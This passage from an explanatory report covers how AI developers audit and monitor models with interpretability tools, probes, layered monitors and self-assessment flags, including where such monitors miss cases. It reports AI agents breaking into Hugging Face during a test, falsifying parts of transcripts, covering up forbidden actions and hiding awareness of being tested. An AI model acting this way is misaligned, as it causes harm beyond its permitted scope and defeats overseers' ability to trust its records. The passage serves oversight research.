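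Auditors should check a larger fraction of the explanations that make rare but important claims. If 100 of the 10,000 explanations concern deception, a random sample of 300 will include only about three of them. Even if all three are correct, the error rate for deception explanations could still be 63%. If the auditors instead check 60 of those 100 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than three of the 100 are wrong. Companies should therefore sample each type separately, choosing at random within it. Checking only the explanations that look odd would give no reliable estimate for the others.

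Auditors also have to repeat the sampling when the explainer or target changes. If each check took two hours, 300 checks would keep one person busy for about 15 weeks. The harder problem is that some claims, such as the Kyle report, have no decisive check even when they are sampled.

### Audits and production monitors in late 2026

Anthropic's pre-release audits rely mainly on case-by-case evidence, since the auditors treat NLA explanations as hypotheses to test by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also plan to use NLAs in future audits to look for cases where a model is aware of being tested but doesn't write it. This would be more useful for comparing evaluations than for judging single transcripts.

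Companies also use interpretability tools after something goes wrong. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put significant effort into investigating such incidents. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. They need case-by-case evidence for this, because a good average record can't establish what happened in a particular incident.

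Investigators can't gather that evidence without access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, investigated the incident on site for six days. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and METR couldn't query the main model involved. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

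Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. He partly blames the tools, citing the DeepMind team's judgment that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long tasks in complex environments. This is another reason to doubt that success on short, simple tests will carry over. But even a perfect explainer would not have helped investigators who couldn't run the model, so companies should preserve both the model and its exact inputs after an incident.

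NLAs take too much computation to run on everything a model does, so many continuous monitors begin with probes, which turn an activation into a score. A probe can select which conversations a language model should examine, but it doesn't explain anything. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes such systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's probes use all of the model's layers and check both requests and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind's use one middle layer and check only requests, for cyberattacks. In DeepMind's tests, known tricks for getting around safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by people, and neither addresses a model that has learned to evade probes.

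OpenAI applies a similar approach to its own AI agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, then uses a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and ends with automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, classifiers examine the activations at every token the model generates. The same post warns that such signals are worthwhile only if they improve safety more than simpler checks on behaviour do. Trust in the probes rests on a track record because nobody can investigate every token, but the later stages can gather evidence about the particular case.

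Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each reply that has the model report whether the conversation involved potential harm, how urgently a person should review it, and why. For Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure how well the flags agree with another AI system's judgments. They don't measure the accuracy of the one-sentence explanations that come with the flags, which could be wrong even when the flag is right. Anthropic uses the method as an additional layer of protection, and since June it has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

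Some of Anthropic's production monitors now also use tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution seems right, since people usually have to decide whether to believe a monitor's explanation before anyone can run an experiment to test it.

In a layered system, later checks can correct the first layer's false alarms, but they never examine the cases it misses. For those, a company must rely on the first layer's track record unless it also checks a random sample of unflagged activity. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating its monitors, alongside recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits are especially valuable because they can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for.
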